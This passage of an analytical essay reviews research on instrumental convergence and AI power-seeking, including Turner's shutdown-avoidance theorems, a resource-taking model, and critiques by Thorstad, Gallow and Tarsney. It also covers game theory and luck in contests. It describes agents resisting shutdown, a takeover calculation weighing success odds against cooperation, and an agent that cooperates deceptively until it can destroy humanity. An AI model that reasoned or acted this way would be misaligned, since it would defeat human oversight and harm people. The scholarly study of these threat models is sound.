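Better prediction can also replace some of the experiments that Lee considers the bottleneck. In Yudkowsky's 2025 short story *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a character points to AlphaFold 3, which predicts a protein's folded shape from its genetic sequence. Biologists used to need painstaking X-ray work to determine that shape. She also mentions an AI model that designed new viruses that infect bacteria, some of which worked on the first try. These cases show that intelligence can save much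 trial and error in biology. They are less informative about wars, partly because AlphaFold learned from many structures that biologists had already determined by experiment, and no comparable collection of wars exists.

### Luck and the number of rounds

Chess has no dice or hidden cards. In games that have them, a better player can lose without making a mistake. *Ludometrics* (2018) describes a way to measure how much this matters, which Elias and colleagues proposed in 2012. We line up players so that each would beat the next at least 60 percent of the time, and see how long the line can get. The line might contain 10 to 15 players for chess, but only two or three for the dice game Yahtzee.

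Poker lies in between. *ELO System for Skat and Other Games of Chance* (2021) reports a finding by Öchsler, Dürsch and Lambrecht that poker involves about as much skill as chess would if coin flips replaced 75 percent of the results. In that version of chess, the expected score of a player with a 400-point rating advantage would fall from 0.91 to 0.25 × 0.91 + 0.75 × 0.5, or about 0.60. Even a player who won every game not decided by a coin flip would have an expected score of only 0.625, so no amount of skill would make the winner of a single game easy to predict.

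A small advantage becomes more decisive when a contest is repeated. Suppose a player has a 52 percent chance of winning each round and the rounds are independent. She has about a 66 percent chance of winning the majority of 101 rounds and about a 90 percent chance with 1,001. With 10,001 rounds, she is practically certain to win the majority. Her expected lead grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while the typical effect of luck grows only with the square root of that number.

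Real poker shows the same pattern. In *Beyond Chance?*, Potter van Loon, van den Assem and van Dolder (2015) studied a year of online games with 456 million observations, each recording one player in one hand. They ranked players with at least 1,000 hands in the first six months by their winnings per hand, then looked at how those players did in the next six. If poker were pure chance, the earlier ranking would not predict the later results.

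Players' results in the first period did predict their results in the second, though less than one might expect. Weighted by the number of hands played, the top tenth won about 33 big blinds (a standard forced bet) per hundred hands in the first period and about 5 in the second. The bottom tenth went from losing 36 to losing 6. Some of the original difference came from skill, but much of it was probably luck. In simulations, Potter van Loon and colleagues found that skill outweighs chance after about 1,500 hands, but half of the players in their data had played no more than 71 hands at the stakes studied.

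Whether we can presume that a smarter agent would take control depends partly on whether it would try to do so through one gamble or many small gains. A single bold move could easily fail if its success depends on something the agent can't know. If the agent instead got slightly better deals than everyone else year after year, its advantage would have time to show. A smart agent can also wait to gamble until the odds are good, as a skilled poker player folds weak hands.

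Adding rounds removes luck only if early results don't have too much influence on later ones. In *CodeClash*, the rounds of a tournament are not independent, so 15 rounds are not 15 separate tests of who is better. Luck in an early round of a real contest can also persist, because the winner may have more resources in the next round. Some players may not reach the later rounds at all. A poker player who runs out of money has to leave the table. Similarly, an AI system may not get a second attempt if its first one fails, and people may not get another chance if it succeeds.

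### Is skill a single scale?

Yudkowsky's *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* defends treating skill as roughly one scale. Mr. Humman, a small-town chess player, believes that he belongs to a "top tier" of players, none of whom is truly better than another. He says they are good at different tactics, which a single number can't sum up. He gives himself a 40 percent chance against a visiting International Master. Tessa, a young woman in the town, points out that this would require a rating of about 2330, since International Masters have at least 2400. Under the Elo formula, a 70-point gap does give the stronger player an expected score of 0.60. Humman loses the game and learns nothing from it.

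Tessa concedes that nobody has a number inside their head that determines how they play. A full description of a player would include how likely they are to make each move in every possible position. But if we compared two players' descriptions, she suggests, the stronger player's move would be better in perhaps 90 percent of positions, which is why one number predicts results so well.

Humman then argues that intelligence isn't a single scale either, so nothing could be truly smarter than a human. Tessa replies that this would also prove that he is no smarter than a squirrel. Her reply answers anyone who says that minds can't be compared at all, but not someone who accepts that a superintelligence would be much smarter than us and doubts that this would decide a struggle for control. Several readers complained that Humman is a caricature, and one said that no informed critic reasons like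 him.

Another reader objected to the arrows because whether a move is good can depend on the opponent, so chess styles could in principle beat each other in a circle, like rock, paper and scissors. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki and colleagues (2020) studied this possibility in nine games and found that strategies form the shape of a spinning top. Height represents overall strength, and width represents the variety of strategies that beat each other in circles. The top is wide in the middle and narrow at both ends, so circles are common among average strategies and become rarer near perfect play.

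This mostly supports Tessa, because a player near the tip will beat players far below regardless of style. But the pattern varies by game. *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games* (2020) found a strong correlation between strength and the number of circular relations in a league of AI agents playing the strategy game StarCraft II, but not in the board game Hex.

Even perfect play doesn't determine how often a player wins, because beating weaker opponents is partly a separate skill from avoiding mistakes. One reader imagined two chess programs that never throw away a won or drawn position. Among the moves that meet this condition, the first program picks the ones most likely to confuse a human, while the second offers a draw whenever the position is theoretically drawn. If chess is a draw with best play, neither program can lose, but the first beats people every time and the second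 only draws.

The presumption depends most on whether skill in one field carries over to others. There is good evidence that it often does among people. As Tessa says, people who are above average at chess are usually, though not always, above average at other mental tasks. Humans also invented antibiotics and aeroplanes with brains that didn't evolve for either.

Even a modest correlation between abilities could matter if the gap is large enough. Suppose the correlation between mathematical ability and political skill is 0.3. If the relationship is linear, people ten standard deviations above average in mathematics would on average be three standard deviations above average in politics, which is enough to make someone a remarkable politician. But the relationship may not stay linear so far from the average, and a correlation among people needn't hold for AI systems, which are trained very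 differently. Deep Blue's skill at chess, for example, didn't carry over to anything else.

Yudkowsky's International Master is more cautious about this than Tessa. He tells Humman that Humman could surely teach him many things, but not about chess, because the possibilities of chess "are not as wide as the Earth". In a small world like chess, one player can simply be better. Tessa later says that a superintelligence wouldn't have to win every mental contest to take over the world. She is right, but it would have to win the ones that matter, and we can't tell which those are from a general scale of intelligence.

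## Why would agents with different goals come into conflict?

Agents with different goals might leave each other alone, as a stamp collector and a marathon runner usually do. But if the instrumental convergence thesis is right, people and AI agents will want many of the same resources, whatever else they want. Omohundro and Bostrom argued for the thesis informally. Others have since tried to prove it with mathematical models, which make its assumptions easier to see.

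### Taking resources from places the agent doesn't care about

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models the world as a set of regions. At each step, an agent chooses one action for each region. Some actions use up resources and others produce them, and all the regions share a single pool. Resources include energy, raw materials, and technologies that make new actions possible. The agent values each region according to its final state and carries out the feasible plan with the highest total value.

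An agent that doesn't care at all what happens in one region might still act there to gain resources for use in others. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for a region a "cheap lunch" if it eventually returns all the resources it uses and produces new ones, as when solar panels generate more energy than it took to build them. They prove that if the resources from a cheap lunch would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, all of its best plans take resources from the region.

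A little concern for the region doesn't change this. Let $\Delta$ be the difference in value, for the agent, between the best and the worst state the region could be in. Let $u$ be the best total the agent can achieve elsewhere without the region's resources, and $u^*$ a total it can achieve elsewhere with them. Every best plan still takes resources from the region if

$$u^* > u + \Delta$$

An agent that runs a data centre next to a forest might get a value of 100 from the data centre with its own power supply, and 120 if it also burns wood from the forest. If the state of the forest can change the agent's value by at most 10, the agent will burn wood, because leaving the forest alone would give it at most 110. If the state of the forest can change that value by as much as 30, the theorem no longer applies, and the agent may leave the trees standing.

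In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's toy example, each region is a row of bits. The agent can destroy a bit to gain one unit of energy, or use one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible, but values them more in some regions than in others. If it places no value on 1s in a region and there are enough 0s to flip elsewhere, it destroys every bit in that region except perhaps one. If it does value them, it sets some of the region's bits to 1 and destroys others, so that at most one 0 remains. In both cases, anyone living in the region who wanted its bits arranged differently would not get the arrangement they wanted.

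Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that a powerful AI agent can harvest the Earth as well as the asteroid belt. They are replying to critics who expect such agents to leave us alone because there are so many resources elsewhere in the universe. Each square metre of land receives roughly ten million joules of sunlight a day, and the agent would pass this up only if taking it hindered its goals more than it helped them. Agents in the model trade only as long as trade gives them more than they could get by force or other means. Other critics expect AI agents to trade with people, but Benson-Tilsen and Soares find this reasonable to expect only while the AI isn't much more powerful than all of humanity together.

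Whether the agent in this model takes people's resources depends largely on how much of its own it would use up in doing so, and the model doesn't explain what determines that amount. The model treats other agents only as features of a region, and the agent can already predict their reactions. The agent also finds the best plan without having to search for it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge both limits. Their theorems give us good reason to think that such an agent would take our resources if this used up few of its own, but people who defend themselves might make it use up many more.

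### Which choices do most goals favour?

In the forest example, we know the agent's goals. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to establish what agents would do under most of the goals they could have. Thorstad reconstructs their argument in detail.

Turner and colleagues use a Markov decision process, a standard model in machine learning. The world has a finite number of states. At each step, the agent takes an action that leads to a new state and receives that state's reward. What the agent can do next depends only on its current state. Later rewards count for less, since the agent multiplies a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns the highest possible total discounted reward.

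The power of a state, roughly, is how much an agent could earn from there on average if we don't know which states it finds rewarding. The exact definition is

$$\text{Power}(s, \gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $R$ is the reward function, which gives each state its reward, and $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the total reward that the best policy for $R$ earns starting from state $s$. $\mathbb{E}$ means we average over all the reward functions we consider possible. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent gets the reward for its current state whatever it does next. The fraction at the front keeps the result from growing without limit as $\gamma$ gets close to 1.

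A simple example shows why agents tend to prefer more options. An agent can go left, where it shuts down for good, or right, to a junction from which it can reach any of $n$ end states. It stays forever in whichever end state it enters, and it is patient enough that the single step at the junction doesn't matter. The rewards are random, with no state favoured and no two rewards equal. Each of the $n+1$ end states, including shutdown, is then equally likely to have the highest reward, so the best one lies to the right with probability $n/(n+1)$.

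| End states to the right ($n$) | Probability that the agent avoids shutdown |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 0.90 |
| 99 | 0.99 |

If each reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, shutdown has a power of 0.5, because the agent gets only one random reward. With nine end states, the junction has a power of 0.9, the average of the highest of nine such numbers. The agent usually avoids shutdown because shutdown is one outcome and there are nine others, not because it values survival for its own sake.

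Turner and colleagues define "most" by swapping rewards between states, so that their result doesn't depend on a particular random process. For example, an agent that gets a reward of 4 for shutdown and rewards of 3, 2 and 1 for three other end states wants to shut down. But only 6 of the 24 ways to distribute these rewards over the four states give shutdown the highest reward. With the other 18, the agent prefers to go right.

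Their theorem applies the same kind of count to more complicated environments. Suppose one action opens up every option that another does, after relabelling the states, and no third action leads to any of these states. Then, whatever rewards we start with, at least as many rearrangements of them favour the first action as the second. Since an agent usually can't reach any other state after shutdown, Turner and colleagues infer that agents with optimal policies would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could. They also conjecture that patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

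### From possible goals to actual goals

Thorstad thinks this theorem falls far short of establishing the claim of catastrophic goal pursuit, which he distinguishes from two weaker claims. Goal Realization is the claim that some things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue these things.

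Something useful to an agent might still not be worth pursuing. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow remarks that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because it would take too much time and he might well fail.

According to Thorstad, Turner's theorem mostly bears on a later step in the argument. If an AI agent were already trying to disempower humanity, the theorem would help explain why we couldn't simply switch it off. But it doesn't show that the agent would try this in the first place.

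Thorstad also describes an odd way to defuse the threat, which is to replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states where the agent does harmless things, such as counting sheep. The agent can move between these states but never leave the network. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that the agent will tend to go there. In the small case above, with nine end states to the right and 99 Dreamland states to the left, there is about a 92 percent chance that the best of the 108 outcomes is in Dreamland.

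If this worked, we could solve the problem of shutdown by telling AI agents about Dreamland. Presumably it wouldn't, because a sophisticated agent would see that the dreams are all much the same and value them about equally. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this response, but points out that anyone who gives it has stopped counting states. It is plausible that the outcomes open to a surviving agent differ in ways that matter, while the dreams don't, but that is a judgement about which differences agents care about, and the theorem was supposed to work without any information about their goals.

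Thorstad's most important objection is that we can't learn which goals an actual agent is likely to have by counting the ways its goals could be rearranged. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives us someone who prefers robbery, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have been that person. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, only 6 of the 24 ways to assign the four values make helping her the best option, but Thorstad is no more dangerous than before.

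This seems right. Developers don't choose an AI agent's goals at random, so the proportion of possible goals that would give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown isn't the probability that a real agent will avoid it. To estimate that probability, we need to know something about how training shapes goals.

Thorstad concedes that training can go wrong. Developers may reward the wrong thing. One agent was supposed to keep tomatoes watered but was rewarded for seeing few dry ones, so it learned to put a bucket over its head. An agent may also learn a goal that stops matching the intended one in a new setting. One agent learned to open chests with keys, but in places with plenty of keys it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad notes that many of these examples involve very simple systems, and he expects language models to make fewer such mistakes because they understand what people mean.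 When he asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave the right moral reasons.

That answer is evidence that the model knows what people want. It is weaker evidence about what the model would do as an agent with real opportunities, since the orthogonality thesis implies that an agent can know something is wrong without caring. Training doesn't select goals at random, but it could still select troublesome ones. If developers reward agents for finishing difficult projects, for example, they might get agents that are unusually keen on resources. Thorstad's objection removes one reason for expecting power-seeking, but it doesn't show that trained agents will be less interested in power than agents with random goals.

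Another researcher objected to Turner's early results, saying that it was misguided to think about optimal policies at all, because the optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex and require infinite computing power. Turner defended optimal policies as a useful simplification. He later wrote that the critic had been right, and that failing to listen had made his own work much less useful. He still thinks the theorems show something interesting about agents that represent goals internally and plan with them, but he no longer takes them to be about the best possible behaviour for a reward function.

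The difference matters because developers use rewards to adjust a system during training, and the system may end up pursuing something other than reward. It might also learn rules of conduct, such as never deceiving a user, rather than how to plan towards a distant outcome. Turner's critic suggested that neural networks might be much better at learning rules than at learning to plan. If so, almost any reward function could produce agents with little interest in power.

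### What would an agent with random desires do?

Gallow grants for the sake of argument that an AI agent's desires are effectively random. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and assigns a random desirability to each possible world (each way things could turn out). Every world has the same expected desirability, and knowing how much Sia wants one world doesn't help predict how much Sia wants any other.

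Sia can also have desires about its own actions. If it wants to calculate digits of pi, it might prefer not to take time off to deal with humanity. Gallow notes that Turner's work and the resource model start by leaving out such desires. He thinks we should include them, since we are trying to predict what an agent would do in the real world, where it could have them.

If Sia has only two options, random desires are equally likely to favour either. With three or more, Gallow finds a bias towards acts that leave less to chance. The value of an act is an average over the worlds it might lead to, and an average of many random numbers tends to be middling. If the desirabilities follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation $\sigma$, the value of an act $A$ has a standard deviation of

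$$\sigma \sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2}$$

where $P_A(W)$ is the probability that $A$ leads to world $W$. An act with a certain result has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, while an act that could lead to any of four worlds with equal probability has half that. The act with the certain result is therefore more likely to be the best option, and also more likely to be the worst. The bias can be quite small. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, Sia chooses them with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 percent.

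Sia also tends to keep its current desires. Suppose it will have to choose between $a$ and $b$, and can first switch to new desires that favour $a$. If it switches, it will end up in a world where its desires have changed and it gets $a$. If it doesn't switch, it can pick the better of two worlds, one with $a$ and one with $b$. If the desirabilities of these three worlds come from the same distribution, there is a two-thirds chance that the best is one where Sia keeps its desires.

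The last bias is towards choices that allow more choices later. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia is offered a different prize each day and can take it or wait, but the game ends once it takes one. If there are ten prizes and nothing else matters to Sia, the first prize has a one in ten chance of being the best, so Sia waits nine times out of ten. This is the same calculation as in the shutdown case.

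Gallow shows that Sia won't necessarily try to survive. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette with a one in six chance of dying. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Playing can lead to many further choices and the safe option leads to none, so Sia will probably play.

It is also unclear whether these biases would make Sia turn against humanity. Other people force an agent to make decisions, so a world without them might offer Sia fewer choices. A plan to eliminate humanity could also leave a lot to chance, because its result might depend on how people respond. And even if random desires made this plan more likely than many others, it could still be unlikely. Gallow says that people asked for a number up to a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't pick either.

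Gallow therefore denies that his results support Bostrom's description of catastrophe as the default outcome. In his view, they give us no reason to think that catastrophe is more likely than not. But they aren't very reassuring either. He proves that Sia will choose any one of $n$ options with a probability of at least $1/2^{n-1}$. If Sia has four options and one of them is to wipe out humanity, the probability that it chooses that one is at least 12.5 percent. With twenty options the guaranteed minimum is only about two in a million, so we can't conclude much from this minimum until we know how many options to count. Tarsney observes that even a 50 percent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about.

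Nathaniel Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises a more basic problem. Bostrom's argument requires that acquiring extreme amounts of resources would promote almost any goal, but "promote" is hard to define. One possible definition is that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely than doing nothing would. But suppose a job applicant will get the job only by doing nothing further. Doing nothing clearly promotes the applicant's goal, but it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does.

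Sharadin thinks the best version of this account always compares an action with a specific alternative. He argues that neither this account nor its main rival supports Bostrom's claim. Gallow's example of Sia, who only wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, shows the difficulty. Acquiring a power station may help more than doing nothing, but it is worse than going to the shop.

This objection has less force against the resource model, because Benson-Tilsen and Soares compare specific plans, some that take a region's resources and some that don't. But their conclusion holds only if the extra resources lead to a better result, and they wouldn't for an agent that wants milk quickly.

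### When can we rank options by power?

Tarsney defends part of the original idea against Gallow and an earlier version of Thorstad's paper. In his model, an agent makes a series of choices, some with uncertain results, until it reaches a final outcome. Each strategy amounts to a lottery that assigns a probability to every outcome, and an agent has more power if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries. His argument doesn't require separate regions or rewards that add up over time.

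Suppose there are three possible outcomes. With a small budget, an agent can give whichever outcome it likes a 50 percent chance, leaving 25 percent for each of the others. With a large budget, it can raise that chance to 80 percent, leaving 10 percent for each of the others. Any agent that prefers some outcomes to others will want the large budget, whatever its goals. Tarsney proves that this holds whenever one position extends the agent's range of lotteries (the probabilities it can give the outcomes) in every direction, as more money or energy often would. Such an agent will accept at least a small risk of something bad to reach that position.

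If one position offers every lottery over outcomes that another does, plus some more, an agent with randomly drawn goals is more likely than not to choose it. Survival roughly fits this description, because a destroyed agent can no longer affect anything, and a surviving agent could presumably get the same result by doing nothing. Free information fits too, because an agent can always ignore what it has learned.

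Gallow had objected that some definitions make it trivial that power is useful. If power by definition requires no sacrifice, it is useful in the same sense as free birthday candles. Tarsney grants that his results are elementary, but argues that they give a single explanation of why agents with very different goals would want survival, information and resources.

He is also frank about their limits. Most real choices involve trade-offs, so one position rarely offers everything that another does. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and an agent can have either a veto or a boost. The veto rules out one outcome of its choice and makes the other three equally likely. The boost gives one outcome of its choice a 50 percent chance and the others a sixth each. The value of each kind of power depends on how easy the agent is to please:

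| Agent | Expected value of the veto | Expected value of the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0) | 1 | 0.83 |
| Hard to please (one outcome worth 1, three worth 0) | 0.33 | 0.50 |

Unless we know something about an agent's goals, we can't say which position is more powerful in a way that predicts what the agent will choose. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict correctly in every case, even if we only ask which of two positions an agent with random goals is more likely to prefer.

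An agent might also dislike seeking power, however useful it would be. Tarsney suggests that if we know nothing about the agent, we should consider this no more likely than an attraction to power for its own sake, so the overall tendency towards power could remain. But we may know more than that, because developers can try to train an aversion to power into their agents. The agents' attitude to power would then depend on how well the developers succeed. Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of real AI agents will be close to random.

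Even an agent that wants power needn't want to take it from anyone. In one of Tarsney's examples, some friends are ordering a pizza together. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so meek that if anyone suggested something else, the others would agree. Each has absolute power over the toppings without reducing anyone else's. When people want different things and won't defer to each other, one person's power comes at least partly at the expense of others'. That would probably be true of humanity and an agent with conflicting goals, but Tarsney leaves it to others to work out exactly when agents have reason to disempower each other.

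### The chance of winning is part of the motive

According to Tarsney, we can predict more about agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute power, which he defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power doesn't have to make trade-offs, because it can have both the veto and the boost, and anything else it wants. Nobody could have quite this much power in practice, but near-absolute power would be nearly as attractive. Today even the most powerful people can't hope for anything like it, and seeking power is risky and often means giving up other good things, such as a quiet private life. If AI agents are in a similar position, knowing that power is useful may not help us much in predicting what they will do.

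A simple calculation shows how much depends on the agent's chances. Let complete success at taking over be worth 1 to the agent and failure be worth 0. If it doesn't try, it gets a value of $v$ by working with people. It expects to succeed with probability $p$, so trying is worth $p$, and it should try only if

$$p > v$$

Suppose an agent values a successful takeover at 1 and a failed one at 0. If it can get 0.7 by cooperating, it needs a better than 70 percent chance of success to gain from an attempt, so it might not attempt a takeover that would probably succeed. If it expects only 0.05 from cooperating, perhaps because people are about to replace it, a 6 percent chance is enough, and it might attempt a takeover that will probably fail.

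The same is true of the resource model, in which the agent trades with people as long as it gains more from trade than from force. How much it gains from force depends on how strongly people can resist.

Whether AI agents would seek power over us depends partly on how likely they are to succeed, so we can't treat the two questions separately. Someone who presumes that the smarter agent wins will use that presumption both to argue that the agent would succeed and, perhaps without noticing, to explain why it would try. If the presumption is wrong and people would usually defeat such an attempt, a well-informed agent has less reason to make one. But an agent's choice is influenced by its own estimate of its chances, so an overconfident agent might try anyway.

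It also means we may learn little about an agent's goals from its good behaviour. In a passage Sharadin quotes, Bostrom describes an agent that wants to calculate digits of pi and cooperates with people as long as this gets it more digits. When it expects to get more by destroying humanity, it turns on them at once. Its goal is the same throughout, so people who watched it cooperate while its chances of success were poor would have had no warning.

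## Does the better reasoner always do better in game theory?

An Elo rating reflects how well a player has done but doesn't explain why better reasoning should lead to better results. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcomes depend on what other people decide, can sometimes explain why. It also describes situations in which the better reasoner does worse.

A shopkeeper who faces no opponent has to order either umbrellas or sunglasses for the weekend. Umbrellas earn her $100 if it rains, and sunglasses earn her $60 if it stays dry. Either earns nothing in the other weather. If the chance of rain is 50 percent, she should order umbrellas, which earn $50 on average. With a free and perfect forecast, she can order umbrellas before wet weekends and sunglasses before dry ones, which earns her $80 on average.

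In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected utility of a decision (its average value, weighted by probability). According to Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Frank Ramsey and Janina Hosiasson had anticipated his argument decades earlier. Suppose an agent can choose among acts $A_j$, either now or after learning which of several answers $E_k$ is true. Then

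$$\sum_k P(E_k)\,\max_j U(A_j \mid E_k) \;\ge\; \max_j \sum_k P(E_k)\,U(A_j \mid E_k)$$

where $U(A_j \mid E_k)$ is the expected utility of the act if the answer is $E_k$. On the left, the agent picks the best act for each answer. On the right, she has to pick one act for all of them. The left side can't be smaller, because an agent who knows the answer can still do whatever she would have done without it.

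The proof assumes that learning the answer doesn't change how good the acts are, so it doesn't cover someone who spoils a detective story by reading the last page first. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the unrestricted conclusion clearly false for this sort of reason. The theorem also doesn't carry over to agents whose beliefs are too vague to express as exact probabilities, as *Can free evidence be bad?* shows. The most important assumption for contests is that nobody else changes their behaviour because the agent is better informed.

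### Opponents with opposed interests

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Extra information can't hurt a player in such a game, even if the opponent knows about it and reacts.

A player who chooses from a set of strategies $S$ can guarantee herself an average payoff of

$$v = \max_{\sigma \in S}\,\min_{\tau}\, u(\sigma, \tau)$$

where $\sigma$ is her strategy, $\tau$ is her opponent's, and $u$ is her average payoff. Strategies can include choosing at random. John von Neumann proved that in finite games her opponent can also hold her to exactly this amount, which we call the value of the game. If she gets more information or more options, $S$ grows, but all her old strategies are still in it because she can ignore what she has gained. The maximum over a larger set can't be lower. Her opponent may adapt to her new abilities, but the formula already assumes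 that he does whatever is worst for her.

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. If the choices match, the second player pays the first a dollar. If they differ, the first pays the second a dollar. Both should choose at random, and each then breaks even on average. If the first player could see the other's choice in advance, she would win every round. *Complexity and Effective Prediction* (Neyman and Spencer, 2008) calls such a player clairvoyant.

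But a matcher whose only advantage is better reasoning wins nothing on average from an opponent who flips a fair coin. The theory guarantees that better reasoning won't hurt her in a game like this, but it doesn't guarantee how much she will gain.

### How much larger must the better machine be?

One way to study this is to have finite automata play matching pennies against each other forever. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Its current state determines its move, and that state and the opponent's move together determine its next state. A machine with more states has more memory and can follow more complicated patterns. Each player picks a machine, possibly at random, and receives that machine's average payoff per round.

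Suppose the smaller machine has up to $k$ states and the larger one up to $m$. In *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, Ben-Porath (1993) proved that if $(\log m)/k$ approaches zero as both machines grow, the value of any repeated zero-sum game between them approaches the value of a single round. In matching pennies, the larger machine's advantage therefore disappears in the limit.

This condition holds even if $m$ is a large power of $k$, such as $k^{10}$. The larger machine must be exponentially larger to keep its advantage as both machines grow. The theorem covers only this limit, so a moderately larger machine may still gain something when both machines are small.

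Neyman and Spencer worked out how large a machine must be to predict its opponent almost perfectly. In matching pennies, it needs about $2^k$ states if its opponent has $k$. When $k$ is 1,000, that is about $10^{301}$ states, far more than the $10^{30}$ in a machine with $k^{10}$ states. Performance doesn't jump suddenly at $2^k$, since a machine with about $1.999^k$ states does nearly as well.

In their proof, the larger machine stores many random sequences, each slightly more than $k$ moves long, and tries them one after another. Since the smaller machine has only $k$ states, it must return to an earlier state before the sequence ends. If the larger machine has guessed nearly all the moves in between correctly, it repeats that stretch and traps the smaller machine in a losing loop forever. A random guess at $k$ coin flips has only a one in $2^k$ chance of being right, so the number of sequences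 the larger machine needs grows exponentially with $k$.

Makarov (2020), in *Playing odds and evens with finite automata*, found nearly the same threshold for a stricter task in this game. A single machine with roughly $2^n$ states can beat every machine with $n$ states in all but finitely many rounds, and no much smaller machine can.

The length of the game also matters. Neyman and Spencer report that a sufficiently large machine can exploit a $k$-state opponent if the number of rounds grows faster than $k \log k$. Neyman had conjectured that if the number of rounds grows more slowly than this, even a machine of unlimited size gains nothing in the limit.

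So a player with far less memory than her opponent can sometimes protect herself by being unpredictable. This works in matching pennies because the right way to randomise is obvious. In chess, a weak player who moved at random would lose quickly, and she can't play the perfect strategy because nobody knows it. The automata results are about how hard it is to outguess someone, which is only one of the things a smarter agent might do.

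### When it helps to have no choice

Most conflicts aren't zero-sum, because there is usually some outcome that both sides want to avoid. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or drive straight on. Here are the payoffs, with Ruth's first:

| | Sam swerves | Sam drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Ruth drives straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

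Each driver wants to drive straight while the other swerves, but a crash is much worse than the embarrassment of swerving. If neither can commit beforehand, one equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither driver gains by changing strategy alone) is for each to drive straight with 10 percent probability. Each then gets an average payoff of −0.1.

Now Ruth pulls off her steering wheel and throws it out of the window while Sam is watching. Sam can get −1 by swerving or −10 by driving on, so he swerves, and Ruth gets 1. Sam has reasoned perfectly and still does worse than Ruth, who doesn't need to reason at all once the wheel is gone. A machine that could only drive straight ahead would do just as well in her place.

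Ruth has gained by giving up an option, and Sam has lost because Ruth knows he has information. If Sam wore a blindfold and Ruth knew this, throwing away the wheel couldn't influence him, and they could be back in the equilibrium where he gets −0.1. Compared with that equilibrium, being able to see lowers his payoff by 0.9. Good's theorem doesn't apply, because Ruth behaves differently when she knows that Sam can see.

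The economist Thomas Schelling made this kind of move famous in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), where he argued that a negotiator can gain power over an opponent by binding herself. It works in Chicken because Sam wants to avoid the crash as much as Ruth does, so she can leave him to prevent it. It doesn't work in zero-sum games. In matching pennies, for example, a player who visibly commits to heads will lose.

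A defender of the presumption that the smarter agent wins could fairly reply that the smarter driver would have seen this coming and thrown out his own wheel first. A good reasoner may find commitments that nobody else has thought of, and may be better at telling a real commitment from a bluff. But once the other driver has made a real commitment that the smarter driver can't undo, his intelligence can only help him see that he should give in. If both drivers throw out their wheels at the same moment, they both get −10. The result may depend more on who can commit first, and how visibly, than on who reasons better.

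Some experimental evidence suggests that knowing about differences in intelligence can make things worse. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players about each other's intelligence. This reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player is tempted to exploit the other's cooperation, because more intelligent players put less trust in less intelligent partners. They also tested the Battle of the Sexes, in which two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. When the two outcomes were not very unequal, disclosure disrupted coordination because the more intelligent players tried to force the outcome they preferred.

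### Do reasoners drive out everyone else?

In *Evolution of Smart-n Players*, Stahl (1991) built a model to test whether better reasoners would become more common if success allowed them to multiply. He hoped it might justify the usual assumption in game theory that all players are extremely intelligent.

In his model, a large population repeatedly plays the same two-player game with random partners. "Dumb" players always use one fixed strategy. "Smart-1" players know how the dumb players behave and pick a reasonable response. "Smart-2" players also anticipate the smart-1 players, and so on. Types become more common if they earn more than average and rarer if they earn less.

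If repeated reasoning about what sensible players would do rules out all but one strategy, dumb players with any other strategy die out. But the dumb players who happen to have the right strategy earn as much as the smart ones, so they survive. Stahl proved that as long as there is an upper limit on smartness, smart players never drive out the dumb ones for good. If smarter players also have to give up more of their payoff to maintain their smartness, the smartest types can die out instead.

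Stahl knew that a fixed game favours players with fixed habits. He conjectured that smart players would do better if the game kept changing, but thought the comparison would be unfair, because evolution could also give dumb players a separate habit for each game. With $N$ games and $M$ strategies in each, there are $M^N$ such sets of habits. Ten games with three strategies each give 59,049 sets, and some of them would pick the right strategy in every game.

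*The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication* (Robalino and Robson, 2016) models players who keep facing new situations. In the simplest version, one player goes left or right, and a second player then picks one of two outcomes. The players know their own preferences but not each other's. From time to time a new possible outcome appears, which creates many games that nobody has played before.

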